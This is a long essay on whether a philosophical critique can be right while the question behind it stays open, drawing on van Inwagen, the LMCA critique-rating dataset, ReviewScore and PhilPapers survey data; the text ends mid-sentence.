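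A critic can also be right that a moral judgement rests on a false factual belief. Suppose someone approves of an experiment on pigs because she thinks it will show whether a drug is safe for children. If pigs break the drug down differently from children, the experiment will not show whether it is safe for them. A critic who points this out is right by the standards she already holds, and does not have to persuade her to care more about pigs.

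A person can hold consistent and well-informed views without noticing everything they imply. Someone who believes in maximising total welfare may never have considered a world of a trillion lives that are barely worth living. A critic who describes this world to her, and says that she cannot really accept the principle, is right if she would give it up after thinking the case through. The critic can be right even if she never does so. But she might instead decide that the conclusion is not so bad, in which case the critic was wrong about her. Anyone can claim that opponents would agree on reflection, so a critic should say what they would have to consider and how it would change their minds.

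### Moral criticism and the majority for realism

These criticisms all appeal to something the other person already believes or values, so the view seems to rule out deeper moral criticism. A slave owner might know exactly how much his slaves suffer, make no errors of logic, and still not change his mind however long he reflected, because he does not care. Most people would think he is wrong, not merely that his values differ from theirs.

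Wright replies that someone who rejects moral realism does not have to be tolerant. She can say that the slave owner has a serious moral failing, though not a failure to perceive some independent fact. People can recognise such a failing only from a moral point of view, but she has one and is entitled to use it. She can also believe in moral progress. Wright suggests that a moral claim may count as true if people could justify it at some stage and no further information or scrutiny would undo the justification. A defence of slavery that satisfied its readers in 1800 could fail this test even if none of them could see what was wrong with it.

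This reply allows people to condemn the slave owner, but not to say that he has overlooked anything. Realists will think this leaves out something important, because they believe his cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone's moral point of view. Wright answers that if whole cultures can be doomed to miss the moral facts, people have little reason to be reassured by those facts, since their own culture might be one that misses them. The two sides disagree about what makes the criticism right, but the realist's argument would be no more likely to persuade the slave owner.

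Another objection is that most philosophers are moral realists. In the 2020 survey, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% favoured anti-realism and 12% gave another answer. On a more detailed question, only 11% favoured expressivism and 5% error theory. Wright also acknowledges psychological research suggesting that many people without philosophical training think of morality as objective.

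This is some evidence for realism, but majorities in philosophy are weak evidence when the minority has read the same arguments. The realists also disagree about what the moral facts are, since no ethical theory has majority support. And someone can be a realist about the wrongness of slavery while doubting that there is one correct way to compare populations of different sizes. Respondents were much more evenly divided about aesthetic value, which 44% considered objective and 41% subjective, so many of them seem to be realists about some values and not others.

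## The view that a critique can be right while the question stays open

Two philosophers who disagree about whether beauty is objective can still agree that a particular argument for its objectivity is bad, perhaps because it uses a word in two senses or assumes what it is supposed to prove. On this view, a critique succeeds or fails against a particular argument, in light of the points people have already made. So people may be able to tell that a critique is right without knowing whether the question behind it has an answer.

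Cooper and colleagues observe that few of the large debates in philosophy have ended. Yet both sides often regard the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments rather than answers. A defender of the view must still say what it takes for a critique to succeed. If a critique had to persuade nearly every philosopher, hardly any would ever have succeeded, and focusing on arguments instead of answers would have no advantage.

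### Whom an argument has to persuade

Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, prefers to define a knockdown argument as one whose conclusion it would be strongly irrational to reject for anyone who understands the argument and has no reason to doubt that they understand it. He rejects defining it as an argument that convinces every expert, because experts who share a bias might all accept a terrible argument, and some might never have heard of a good one.

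This definition allows for some disagreement. The Flat Earth Society has clever members who know the evidence that the Earth is round, and their refusal to accept it does not weaken that evidence. But the definition does not allow for disagreement among reasonable experts. Peter van Inwagen once believed there was a knockdown argument for Church's thesis, a claim about which calculations people can carry out by following fixed rules. He changed his mind about the argument when he learned that the mathematician László Kalmár doubted the thesis, because he was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational. In a long philosophical dispute, anyone who claims to have a knockdown argument has to say that many respected colleagues are strongly irrational, which is rarely plausible.

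Van Inwagen (2005) proposes a lower standard in *The Problem of Evil*. He imagines an atheist and a theist who debate before an audience of agnostics and do not try to persuade each other. The agnostics are highly intelligent and want only to find out the truth. Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* that the agnostics start with no leaning towards either side, and that everyone involved has unlimited time and patience. An argument succeeds if its proponent could use it to convert the agnostics despite the best replies of an ideal opponent.

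The critic's task in this debate is much easier. When the atheist argues that God would not have allowed evil, the theist only has to keep the agnostics agnostic. Van Inwagen compares this to defending a friend. Clarissa, a single mother, left her two young children alone for several hours late at night, and Harriet concludes that she is unfit to raise them. You point out that one of the children may have fallen ill, and that Clarissa, who has no phone or car, may have gone to find help. You do not know whether this happened, but if Harriet has no reason to rule it out, your objection succeeds, and whether Clarissa is a good mother remains an open question. The alternative must be a real possibility, so a lawyer could not raise serious doubt by suggesting that the defendant might have an identical twin nobody has heard of.

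Van Inwagen concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds, where success means being able to convert ideal agnostics. He reasons that if an argument could do this, its conclusion would probably have more support among real philosophers than any such thesis has. By the same standard, nearly every competent critique of such an argument succeeds, so success doesn't distinguish an excellent critique from an adequate one. David Alexander objects that the standard makes it far too easy to show that the argument from evil fails, and implies that people who are agnostic about a philosophical question should remain so forever. In *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) find it odd that van Inwagen rejected stricter standards because no philosophical argument could meet them, and then adopted one with the same result.

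Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object to van Inwagen's definition of success. An obviously valid argument for a philosophical thesis from premises that everybody knows would surely be a success, they argue, but it could not convert ideal agnostics, who would know the premises too and would already have drawn the conclusion. Hu replies that even a perfect logician may never have thought about two known facts together, which saves the definition but not van Inwagen's pessimism about philosophical arguments. For example, most people know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that mourners send flowers to graves, without ever having concluded that mourners send reproductive organs to graves.

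Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, keeps the competent agnostics but demands less of the argument. Van Inwagen compares his audience to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna points out that jurors need such a high standard because they are also deciding whether to hold someone criminally liable. An audience that is only deciding what to believe might reasonably accept a conclusion that is clearly more likely than not. He also doubts that ideal agnostics would all react the same way, since intelligent, unbiased people can have different intuitions. On his account, an argument succeeds if enough ideal agnostics judge that it provides the evidence needed to know the conclusion, supposing the conclusion is true. He leaves open how many are enough.

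An argument can meet Hanna's standard despite lasting disagreement. Suppose that all philosophers know the arguments for some thesis and 70% of them accept it. Van Inwagen would take the other 30% as strong evidence that the arguments fail, whereas Hanna thinks they may show only that the arguments could be stronger. He adds that very demanding standards tend to defeat themselves. Anyone who holds that arguments fail unless they remove all reasonable doubt needs an argument for that claim, and that argument will almost certainly leave room for reasonable doubt. In practice, nobody can consult ideal agnostics, so people have to guess how they would react, and will be tempted to guess that the agnostics would agree with them.

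Fischer and Tognazzini suggest treating an argument's success as a matter of degree. An argument would succeed to the extent that it made a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept its conclusion. If it raised her confidence from 50% to 60%, it would be a modest success, and a critic who brought her back to 51% would have removed most of its force. They also think that some arguments succeed without changing anyone's mind about the conclusion, by drawing a useful distinction or revealing an assumption that both sides had made.

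Another standard requires that people could have reason to believe the premises without already believing the conclusion. The argument that God exists because God wrote the Bible fails this standard, since nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise. Whether an argument meets the standard can depend on how it is used. According to an abstract listed on PhilArchive, which argues against Ballantyne, arguments that are decisive outside philosophy may beg the question when people use them to support philosophical conclusions. Geologists, for example, can show that the continents move. It seems to follow that continents exist, and so that philosophers who believe only in particles are wrong. But these philosophers will say that the geologists have detected only moving particles arranged in the shape of a continent.

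Premises can have independent support that many people overlook or underrate, so this standard is also compatible with lasting disagreement. *Individualised Philosophical Success* (2021) also denies that successful philosophical arguments are always publicly recognised as successful. But independent support does not by itself make an argument successful, because a supported premise can still be false. Gettier's objection does well by both this standard and Hanna's. Most people who hear the story agree that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and they do not need a theory of knowledge to judge this.

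### Centrality and strength

The most detailed account of success comes from the LMCA dataset. Cooper and colleagues judge a critique by how far it should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling, not by whether it would convert an audience. Success still depends on context, meaning the text under attack and what its author can be expected to know, but not on who is listening. Hu points out that if success depended on the listener, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would succeed for mathematicians and fail for politicians who could not follow it.

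Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven items. Centrality measures how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false. Strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. If Alice proposes utilitarianism, Bob can object that people's moral judgements about the trolley problem do not depend only on consequences, or he can raise a problem about infinite amounts of welfare. The trolley objection is more central because it attacks the idea that only consequences matter. But Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute, while the trolley objection will always rely on intuition.

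Multiplying the two scores gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes:

$$\text{refutation} = \text{centrality} \times \text{strength}$$

If both scores are 0.5, the critique refutes a quarter of the position, so someone who was certain of it should now be 75% confident.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate centrality with a position that rests on two independent claims, X and Y. Each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish the conclusion Z. If nothing else supports Z, its probability is

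$$P(Z) = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

When a critic refutes X, Z depends on Y alone and its probability falls to 0.5. The critic has removed a third of the original probability, so the centrality of X is

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.5}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because Z would have no support left. If the author had been sure of Y and mentioned X only as a fallback, the centrality of X would be close to 0.

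If the critic only casts doubt on X, halving its probability to 0.25, the probability of Z falls to 0.625, a sixth less than before. This matches the product of centrality and strength, since a third times a half is a sixth. A critic who attacks both claims but refutes only X gets a centrality of 1 and a strength of 1/3. The product is 1/3, the same as if she had attacked only X, so a failed extra attack neither strengthens nor weakens the refutation.

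Raters often cannot tell whether a critique should score low on centrality or on strength. A critic of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, might show that the system violates some criterion and wrongly insist that the criterion is vital. One rater may see a weak attack on the whole position and give it 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another may see a successful attack on an unimportant claim and give the reverse. The product of the scores is 0.09 in both cases, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

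Correctness is the share of a critique's statements that are true, with more weight on those that matter most to the critique. A critique can score 1 for correctness and still be worthless. Suppose an author claims only that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. A critic replies that the single transferable vote is more likely to elect extremists. Even if that is true, the critique's centrality is 0, because the author never said that the system was better overall.

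Other true statements have no strength. A critic who says that a policy "could have other downsides", without naming any, tells the policy's author nothing new. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". Appeals to authority have no strength either. It is true that most philosophers are atheists, but saying so does not identify a flaw in an argument for the existence of God.

Conversely, a critique can be full of errors and still refute its target. If nine of its ten arguments are wrong and the tenth is decisive, its product of centrality and strength is the same as if it had made only the tenth argument. Its overall score will be lower, though, because raters start from that product and then adjust for insight, clarity and mistakes. A perfect refutation in a confused and inaccurate text might get only 0.5.

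Under the rubric, a critique should also get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a text. It should lose some strength if the author could avoid it with a small, obvious change. Cooper and colleagues make an exception for methods and experiments. A critique that finds a loophole in a technique for aligning AI systems should score highly even if the loophole is easy to close, presumably because someone might otherwise use the technique as it stands. Apart from the allowance for obvious repairs, the scores measure damage to the theory as written, so they do not show whether a better version, which philosophers often produce, would survive.

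### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One text in the dataset claims to refute a principle associated with Hume, that no one can deduce what ought to be the case from premises that only describe what is the case. It borrows its characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

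The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the text, both premises are descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other states that certain beliefs are true. Three people rated two critiques of this argument, and the table lists their scores in the same order throughout.

| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first premise already contains an "ought" | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 |
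| The second premise is a claim about what people ought to do | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The critique of the first premise fails because "ought" appears there only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, which could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. The critique of the second premise succeeds because the argument works only if that premise covers her moral beliefs. The premise then implies that whenever she thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

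Both critics defend Hume's principle and attack something the argument needs. A reader who agrees with Hume should still reject the critique of the first premise, even though she likes its conclusion. The successful critique does not prove that Hume was right either, because some other argument might derive an "ought" from an "is".

A defender of the argument could also reply that the second premise is not itself a moral claim, since it would be a claim about the weather if Aunt Dahlia had opinions only about the weather. Critics might have a good answer, but the example shows that even a critique with three perfect scores for strength can leave something to argue about.

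### A test of human agreement

Cooper and colleagues tested how far people agree by having four to six people rate each of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. At first, they did not see one another's ratings. They then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of a point about the critique or the position, not merely because others disagreed.

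To measure how far one rating is from another, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted sum of differences, which they call a loss:

$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& 0.5\,|\Delta\,\text{overall}| + 0.2\,|\Delta(\text{centrality} \times \text{strength})| \\ &+ 0.1\,|\Delta\,\text{clarity}| + 0.1\,|\Delta\,\text{correctness}| \\ &+ 0.05\,|\Delta\,\text{dead weight}| + 0.05\,|\Delta\,\text{single issue}| \end{aligned}$$

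Here Δ is the difference between the two ratings on an item. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing to the critique, and "single issue" records how far the critique keeps to one point. The loss is 0 when the two ratings are identical and never exceeds 1. If the reference rating puts clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, each with a weight of one half, because the other scores mean little when readers cannot tell what a critique is arguing.

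The table gives each rater's average distance from the average final rating, from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | The 23 critiques that all six people rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

Even the rater furthest from the average ended up close to it, and closer than GPT-5, the best AI model in the comparison, which had a loss of 0.169 on the full set. Most of the large disagreements shrank to at most 0.3 between any two raters. Many had arisen because people read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Disagreements about correctness were often easy to resolve, because someone had misjudged what share of the statements was true.

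In one case, the raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was. We would expect this if people can judge a critique without settling the question. But this is only one case, and a better test would use many critiques whose conclusions the raters were known to disagree about.

Three large disagreements remained at the end. One was about how to read a text, and each side still found the other's reading implausible.

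Another critique addressed the position that lack of money does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs to someone whose government had their legs removed at birth, and found it counterintuitive that only the second should count as unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique's strength at 0.30, Kastner and Nguyen at 0.70, and Oesterheld at 0.83. By the loss measure, Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings are 0.40 apart.

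The last example was a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving and compensating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores for strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far someone making this proposal would already have taken the objection into account.

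### Doubts about the agreement

The four people who rated every critique in the test also wrote the paper, and they may share a sense of what a good argument looks like. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more, especially about intuitions. The rest of the dataset depends more on one person, Emery Cooper, who had rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had collected 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so more than half of the critiques still had only one rating.

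Discussion can also produce agreement by itself, since people who argue for seven hours may give in to the most confident speaker, whatever their instructions. The figures after discussion also slightly overstate agreement, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average. Raters agree less when they work separately. Across the wider dataset, Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and the figures for Nguyen and Kastner were 0.151 and 0.159. Some of this gap is expected, since two individuals usually differ more from each other than from a group average.

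There is some evidence that the raters were not just giving in to one another. Before any discussion, Cooper reviewed most of her ratings in the test, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see AI models' ratings at that stage, but thought the second look had helped her much more. A good part of her early disagreement with the group therefore seems to have come from mistakes she could find alone. A second panel, discussing the same critiques separately, would be a stronger test. If both panels arrived at similar ratings, pressure within a group could hardly explain the agreement between them.

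The loss measure makes agreement look somewhat easier than it is. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it does not correct for chance. The average overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, so two raters who gave most critiques a low score would be fairly close even if they had read them carelessly. A correlation avoids part of this problem because it depends on whether people give higher scores to the same critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, LMCA's creators estimate that the best possible ratings would correlate at about 0.85 with the human ones. That is high, although some of it must come from easy cases in which one critique is excellent and another is hopeless.

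Other researchers usually find only moderate agreement among people who rate the quality of arguments, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), and they commonly attribute this to the task's subjectivity. Some doubt that averaging the ratings produces a ground truth. The LMCA raters had a much more detailed rubric and more time. Each rating took them at least several minutes, and sometimes more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. Their care may explain why they agreed more, but so may their similar backgrounds.

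People's judgements of an argument may also depend on what they already believe. A blog post, *Doxastic biases and arguments for religion and other things*, reports that theists find arguments for God stronger than agnostics do, and agnostics find them stronger than atheists do. The difference is not necessarily bias, since some people may be theists because the arguments impressed them. Cooper and colleagues try to limit the effect by asking raters to imagine that they had found the position compelling before they read the critique.

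That instruction helps less when a critique relies on a thought experiment. A rater judging the comparison between the two people without legs has to consider whether it is counterintuitive to call only one of them unfree. Under the rubric, raters should combine their own reaction with a guess about how most people would react, but Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions influenced the scores. Those intuitions also help determine which theory of freedom a person accepts, so some of the disagreement about the question becomes disagreement about the critique. The problem is worse if a position depends entirely on a contentious claim, such as that God exists, and the critic simply denies it, because the rater then has to judge the large question itself.

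Raters also have to decide how much background to assume. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critic appeals to the person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so on this view the choice has not harmed anyone. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters who ignore these objections will give the critique a fairly high score, but those who consider them should also consider the replies, and may end up having to settle much of population ethics.

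Cooper and colleagues aimed for a balance between these approaches, but the raters did not always agree on where it lay. To fix this, Cooper and colleagues propose supplying more context. If the text about embryos had already discussed the person-affecting view, the raters would have known what to take for granted. But more context also makes a critique's success more temporary, because a critique that is right about a text that overlooks the person-affecting view can fail against a later version that answers it.

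### Single premises and whole objections

Disagreement about a whole critique may hide agreement about its parts. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, found signs of this in peer reviews of 40 papers submitted to an AI conference. Annotators asked to judge whether the reviewers' criticisms were factually right disagreed when a criticism combined true premises with false ones, or depended on a false premise that the reviewer had not stated. The annotators were giving the premises different weights without saying so.

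Ryu and colleagues therefore used an AI model to break down 422 criticisms into their stated and unstated premises, and software to check that the premises logically implied each criticism's conclusion. This produced 1,748 premises, about four per criticism. Fifteen graduate students, working in groups of three, rated whether each premise was true, and AI models did the same. The students and the models also rated each criticism as a whole.

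Ryu and colleagues measured agreement between the people and the models with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the four models in this comparison, kappa rose from between 0.09 and 0.18 for whole criticisms to between 0.19 and 0.39 for single premises, at least doubling for each model.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. If two judges agree about each premise 90% of the time, independently, they will agree about all four premises of a typical criticism only 66% of the time. When they disagree about a criticism because of one premise, they would do better to find that premise than to argue about the overall verdict.

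These figures measure agreement between people and models. The students agreed with one another only moderately, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 across the groups. Many of the premises were about what a paper contained, which anyone can look up, so they were easier to judge than a premise about free will. Some were trivial statements that the model had added to make the logic work. Agreement was lowest for criticisms that gave no reasons, partly because many of these expressed a value judgement.

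Breaking an objection into premises also doesn't settle how important it is. Two reviewers may agree that a paper omits a comparison and that such comparisons are useful, but disagree about whether the omission justifies rejecting the paper. In LMCA's terms, they agree that the objection is correct but disagree about how central it is.

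## What explains lasting disagreement

Two people can agree that an objection is sound and still disagree about the question behind it for the rest of their lives. Realists think this happens because the questions are hard. If so, specialists should do better than other philosophers, and some questions should eventually get settled. If the disputes are mostly verbal, they should end once people clarify their terms. If the answers depend on values, they should vary with philosophers' temperaments or politics. Someone who holds only that a critique can succeed while the question stays open can accept any of these explanations.

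### Specialists and other philosophers

Philosophy has no answer key, so nobody can check directly whether specialists are right more often, only whether they agree with one another more. Bourget and Chalmers matched each question in their 2020 survey to one or two areas of specialisation and compared specialists in those areas with everyone else, excluding "other" answers.

| Answer | Specialists in | Share of specialists | Share of others |
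|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | Aesthetics | 75% | 53% |
| Morality rests on general principles | Normative ethics | 76% | 59% |
| Laws of nature are only patterns in what happens | Metaphysics | 26% | 40% |
| Classical logic is correct | Logic | 54% | 73% |
| The standard for "knowing" shifts with context | Epistemology | 50% | 71% |
| A system that answers questions in Chinese purely by following rules (the "Chinese room") understands Chinese | Cognitive science | 40% | 19% |

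Specialists agree with each other more than their colleagues do on the questions in the top half of the table, and less on those in the bottom half. The two groups differed significantly on 26 two-answer questions, and specialists were closer to agreement on about two thirds of these. They did not differ significantly from their colleagues on free will or moral realism.

This partly supports the realists' prediction, but, as in the philosophy of religion, who chooses to specialise could explain much of it. Among metaphysicians, 69% think that questions about what exists have substantial answers, against 40% of other philosophers. Someone who thinks such questions are empty has little reason to make a career of them. Specialists in different fields can also differ from other philosophers in opposite ways. Historians of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy are more likely than other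 philosophers to accept the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that everything has an explanation (61% to 42%), while metaphysicians are less likely to accept it (36% to 47%).

A realist can explain the divided specialists too. Logicians know rivals to classical logic that most of their colleagues have never studied, so non-specialists may agree only because they don't know the alternatives. But if realists can count both agreement and disagreement among specialists in their favour, comparing specialists with non-specialists is a weak test of realism.

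### Rejecting the question

Philosophers who think a question is confused or has no answer could say so in the survey, and few did. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that of 1,758 respondents, 2.5% called the question too unclear to answer, 1% said there was no fact of the matter, and another 4.6% were undecided. A larger share, 7%, said there was no fact about whether the traveller survives the teletransporter, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). That makes sense, because someone who knows what the machine does to every atom may feel that nothing is left to find out.

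For most questions, PhilPeople gives only a total for "other" answers, so the two kinds of doubt together can make up at most 8% on whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 13% on moral realism and 17% on whether the mind is physical. The true figures are probably well below these limits, since on free will the two made up only a quarter of the "other" total.

So most philosophers do not think their own questions are empty, but this is weaker evidence for realism than it looks. An expressivist can answer a question about capital punishment without believing there is a moral fact about it, and two people can each answer a question about free will while using the term in different senses. People who think philosophy is a confusion about words may also be less inclined to fill in a survey of a hundred philosophical questions.

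Specialists' agreement about gender may partly reflect a shared definition. When asked whether gender is biological, psychological, social or unreal, 95% of specialists in gender, race and sexuality said social, compared with 72% of others. Bourget and Chalmers note in *Editors' thoughts* that many people distinguish gender from sex in a way that makes gender social by definition. They acknowledge that the answers partly reflect definitions, and that this is common throughout the survey.

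But clarification does not always reduce disagreement. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, gives the example of theories of truth. Philosophers had long argued over whether truth is correspondence to the facts, something closer to usefulness, or something else. When they began to ask what a theory of truth is for, some added a new answer, pluralism, on which several accounts of truth are correct, and they did not settle on any of the old ones. This is only weak evidence against the verbal view, because clarifying the purpose of a debate is not the same as clarifying its terms. A better test would be to have many pairs of philosophers who disagree restate their dispute without the disputed word, and count how many still disagree.

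### Temperament and politics

In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson gave 314 professional philosophers the PhilPapers questions about their philosophical views, along with questions about personality, well-being, lifestyle and life experiences. Philosophers who denied free will reported more depression and less satisfaction with life. Those who had used psychedelics were more likely to think that moral and aesthetic value are subjective, and those who reported a transformative or self-transcendent experience were more likely to be theists or idealists. Personality traits and demographic characteristics predicted little or nothing about philosophers' views.

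These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. Depression might make people doubt that they have free will, or the doubt might make them depressed. Someone who has had an overwhelming religious experience may also regard it as evidence for God, in which case temperament alone does not explain the link.

The 2020 survey also provides a test of whether a few basic temperaments lie behind most of philosophers' answers. If they do, a few statistical dimensions should capture most of the variation in those answers. Bourget and Chalmers found that the strongest dimension, apparently a mix of rationalism and realism, accounted for 12.3% of the variation, and the next, perhaps a science-friendly outlook, accounted for 8.8%. They warn that such figures depend heavily on which questions are asked. Age matters less, since even its strongest correlation, 0.27 with veganism, which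 is more popular among younger philosophers, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in answers to that question.

Some answers come in clusters. Theists tend to reject physicalism about the mind (which has a correlation of −0.52 with theism) and the view that early abortion is permissible (−0.65). But arguments can connect these beliefs just as temperament can, since people who believe in a god usually believe in at least one nonphysical mind.

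*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a pattern that is harder to attribute to argument. Among communitarians, who give community a central place in politics, 84 would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and 67 would take both. Among all respondents, 334 would take only the closed box and 418 would take both. It is not obvious why a political outlook should bear on Newcomb's problem. However, the pattern came from a search through a long list of groups, and some of the others, such as admirers of Quine, have no particular politics. Communitarians may have less training in decision theory.

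So temperament and politics seem to explain a small part of the disagreement. This does not refute Rescher, because his theory concerns how much weight people give to simplicity or common sense, which a personality questionnaire doesn't measure.

### Order effects

Judgements about imaginary cases are among the main evidence philosophers use, and some of those judgements are unstable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same moral puzzles in different orders. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they made some participants pause and think about other ways of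 describing the case. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they were experts on these puzzles were no less affected by order than the rest.

The 2020 survey suggests how this happens. Among philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge, 84% of those who saw the tram case first would divert the tram, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. Nearly all of those who would push him would also divert the tram, whichever case they saw first. People who have just refused to sacrifice one person for five seem to feel some pressure to refuse again.

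This is a problem for hopeful realists, because a judgement that depends on the order of the questions is poor evidence of a moral fact. It is also awkward for the value view. A philosopher's values presumably do not change between one page of a questionnaire and the next, so her answer cannot depend only on them.

Order effects may help to explain why philosophers disagree about trolley cases, but they probably don't explain why philosophers disagree about God. Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions for order effects and found two, at a level of significance where chance alone would produce about one. One was the tram and footbridge effect, and the other linked two questions with no obvious connection.

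### Questions that leave philosophy

Realists also predict that some questions will get settled, but a selection effect makes the settled ones easy to overlook. When people find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, they tend to found a new science, as they did with physics and psychology, and stop calling the question philosophical. Philosophy will therefore look unsettled no matter how many of its former questions people have answered.

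Suppose philosophers start with 100 questions, of which 80 have answers that people can find and 20 have no answer. Each century they settle a fifth of the answerable questions that remain, and these pass to a science. After five centuries the number of answerable questions left is

$$80 \times 0.8^5 \approx 26$$

Suppose philosophers start with 100 questions, 20 of which have no answer, and settle 54 of the others. If settled questions are no longer called philosophy, anyone who looks only at philosophy will see 46 open questions and no successes. Realists can fairly complain that this hides the progress made. But the 20 questions without answers stay on the list, so their share rises from 20% to 43%, which helps the realists' opponents. Past successes are therefore a poor guide to how many of the remaining questions have answers.

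In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers calls this process disciplinary speciation. He says it is the most popular explanation among philosophers, and he thinks it is partly right, but he sees two limits. One is that the new sciences often left the biggest questions unresolved. Psychologists did not settle the mind-body problem, and linguists did not settle the deepest questions about meaning.

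Chalmers also argues that speciation is too general an explanation. If a hospital discharges everyone who recovers, the people in its beds will be ill, but the discharge policy does not explain what is wrong with any one of them. Speciation likewise explains why the questions still called philosophical are unsettled, but not why the mind–body problem is one of them. Chalmers finds it implausible that all questions are equally easy and that luck decides which get answered first, so he infers that something about these questions, or about the people asking them, must make them hard to settle.

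### Whether healthy inquiry ends in agreement

Helton questions whether lasting disagreement is a failure that needs explaining, as it has seemed so far. She challenges the pro-convergence thesis, the view that an ideal philosophical community would largely agree on the core questions.

Helton imagines two communities, both arbitrarily large and long-lived. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions and argues about details. For example, they all think morality is a matter of maximising pleasure, and dispute only which version of the theory is best. In the second, no consensus lasts, and some members argue that they don't exist. Helton thinks the first community must have gone wrong somewhere, while the second might be flourishing.

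Helton remains suspicious of the first community even when she stipulates that everyone in it thinks freely, so readers' dislike of it may not come from imagining that someone punishes dissent. She also doesn't think philosophers just prefer what they are used to, since many of them are embarrassed by their disagreements and wish they had fewer.

A critic can reply that if the first community reached agreement through compelling reasons, nothing is wrong with that community. Helton answers that it is very hard to imagine how this could happen with anything like present methods, however skilfully people used them. She concludes that either agreement on that scale is a sign that a philosophical community is defective, or present methods are so crude that no amount of using them could produce philosophical knowledge. She calls the second possibility philosophical primitivism and compares it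 to the state of inquiry before science.

The choice seems too stark. For more than three centuries nobody could say how a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would go, but proof was still the right method. Helton could answer that mathematicians had a long record of settling questions, whereas better technique in philosophy has often led to more disagreement, as with theories of truth. That difference is real, but we would also see it if philosophical methods worked very slowly. The suspicion about the first community may only reflect experience of large groups that agreed about God or morality, often for bad reasons. Agreement would then be a warning sign but not a defect in itself.

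Helton's thesis is also limited to some areas of philosophy. It rules out only that questions in those areas have single true answers that philosophers could come to know collectively. The questions could still have several true answers, none, or one that philosophers can never collectively know.

Healthy inquiry need not end in agreement. If the best way to compare populations depends on what a person values, careful people may reach different conclusions without anyone having failed. But if fish feel pain and researchers could find this out, a community that stayed divided forever would have failed to learn something it wanted to know. Dissenters may still help that community by keeping the others from settling too early on a mistake.

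### What lasting disagreement is evidence for

This disagreement does not show that there is nothing to be right about. Chalmers grants that objective truth, where it exists, may draw opinions toward it. But he points out that anti-realism about ethics, even if correct, would not explain why philosophers also disagree about whether anti-realism is correct.

How strongly disagreement supports a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the disagreement is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the chance that philosophers would still disagree about some question is 95% if it has no answer. If it does have an answer, the chance is still high, say 80%, because opponents can usually reject a premise at little cost. Someone who began by thinking it 30% likely that the question has no answer should then move to

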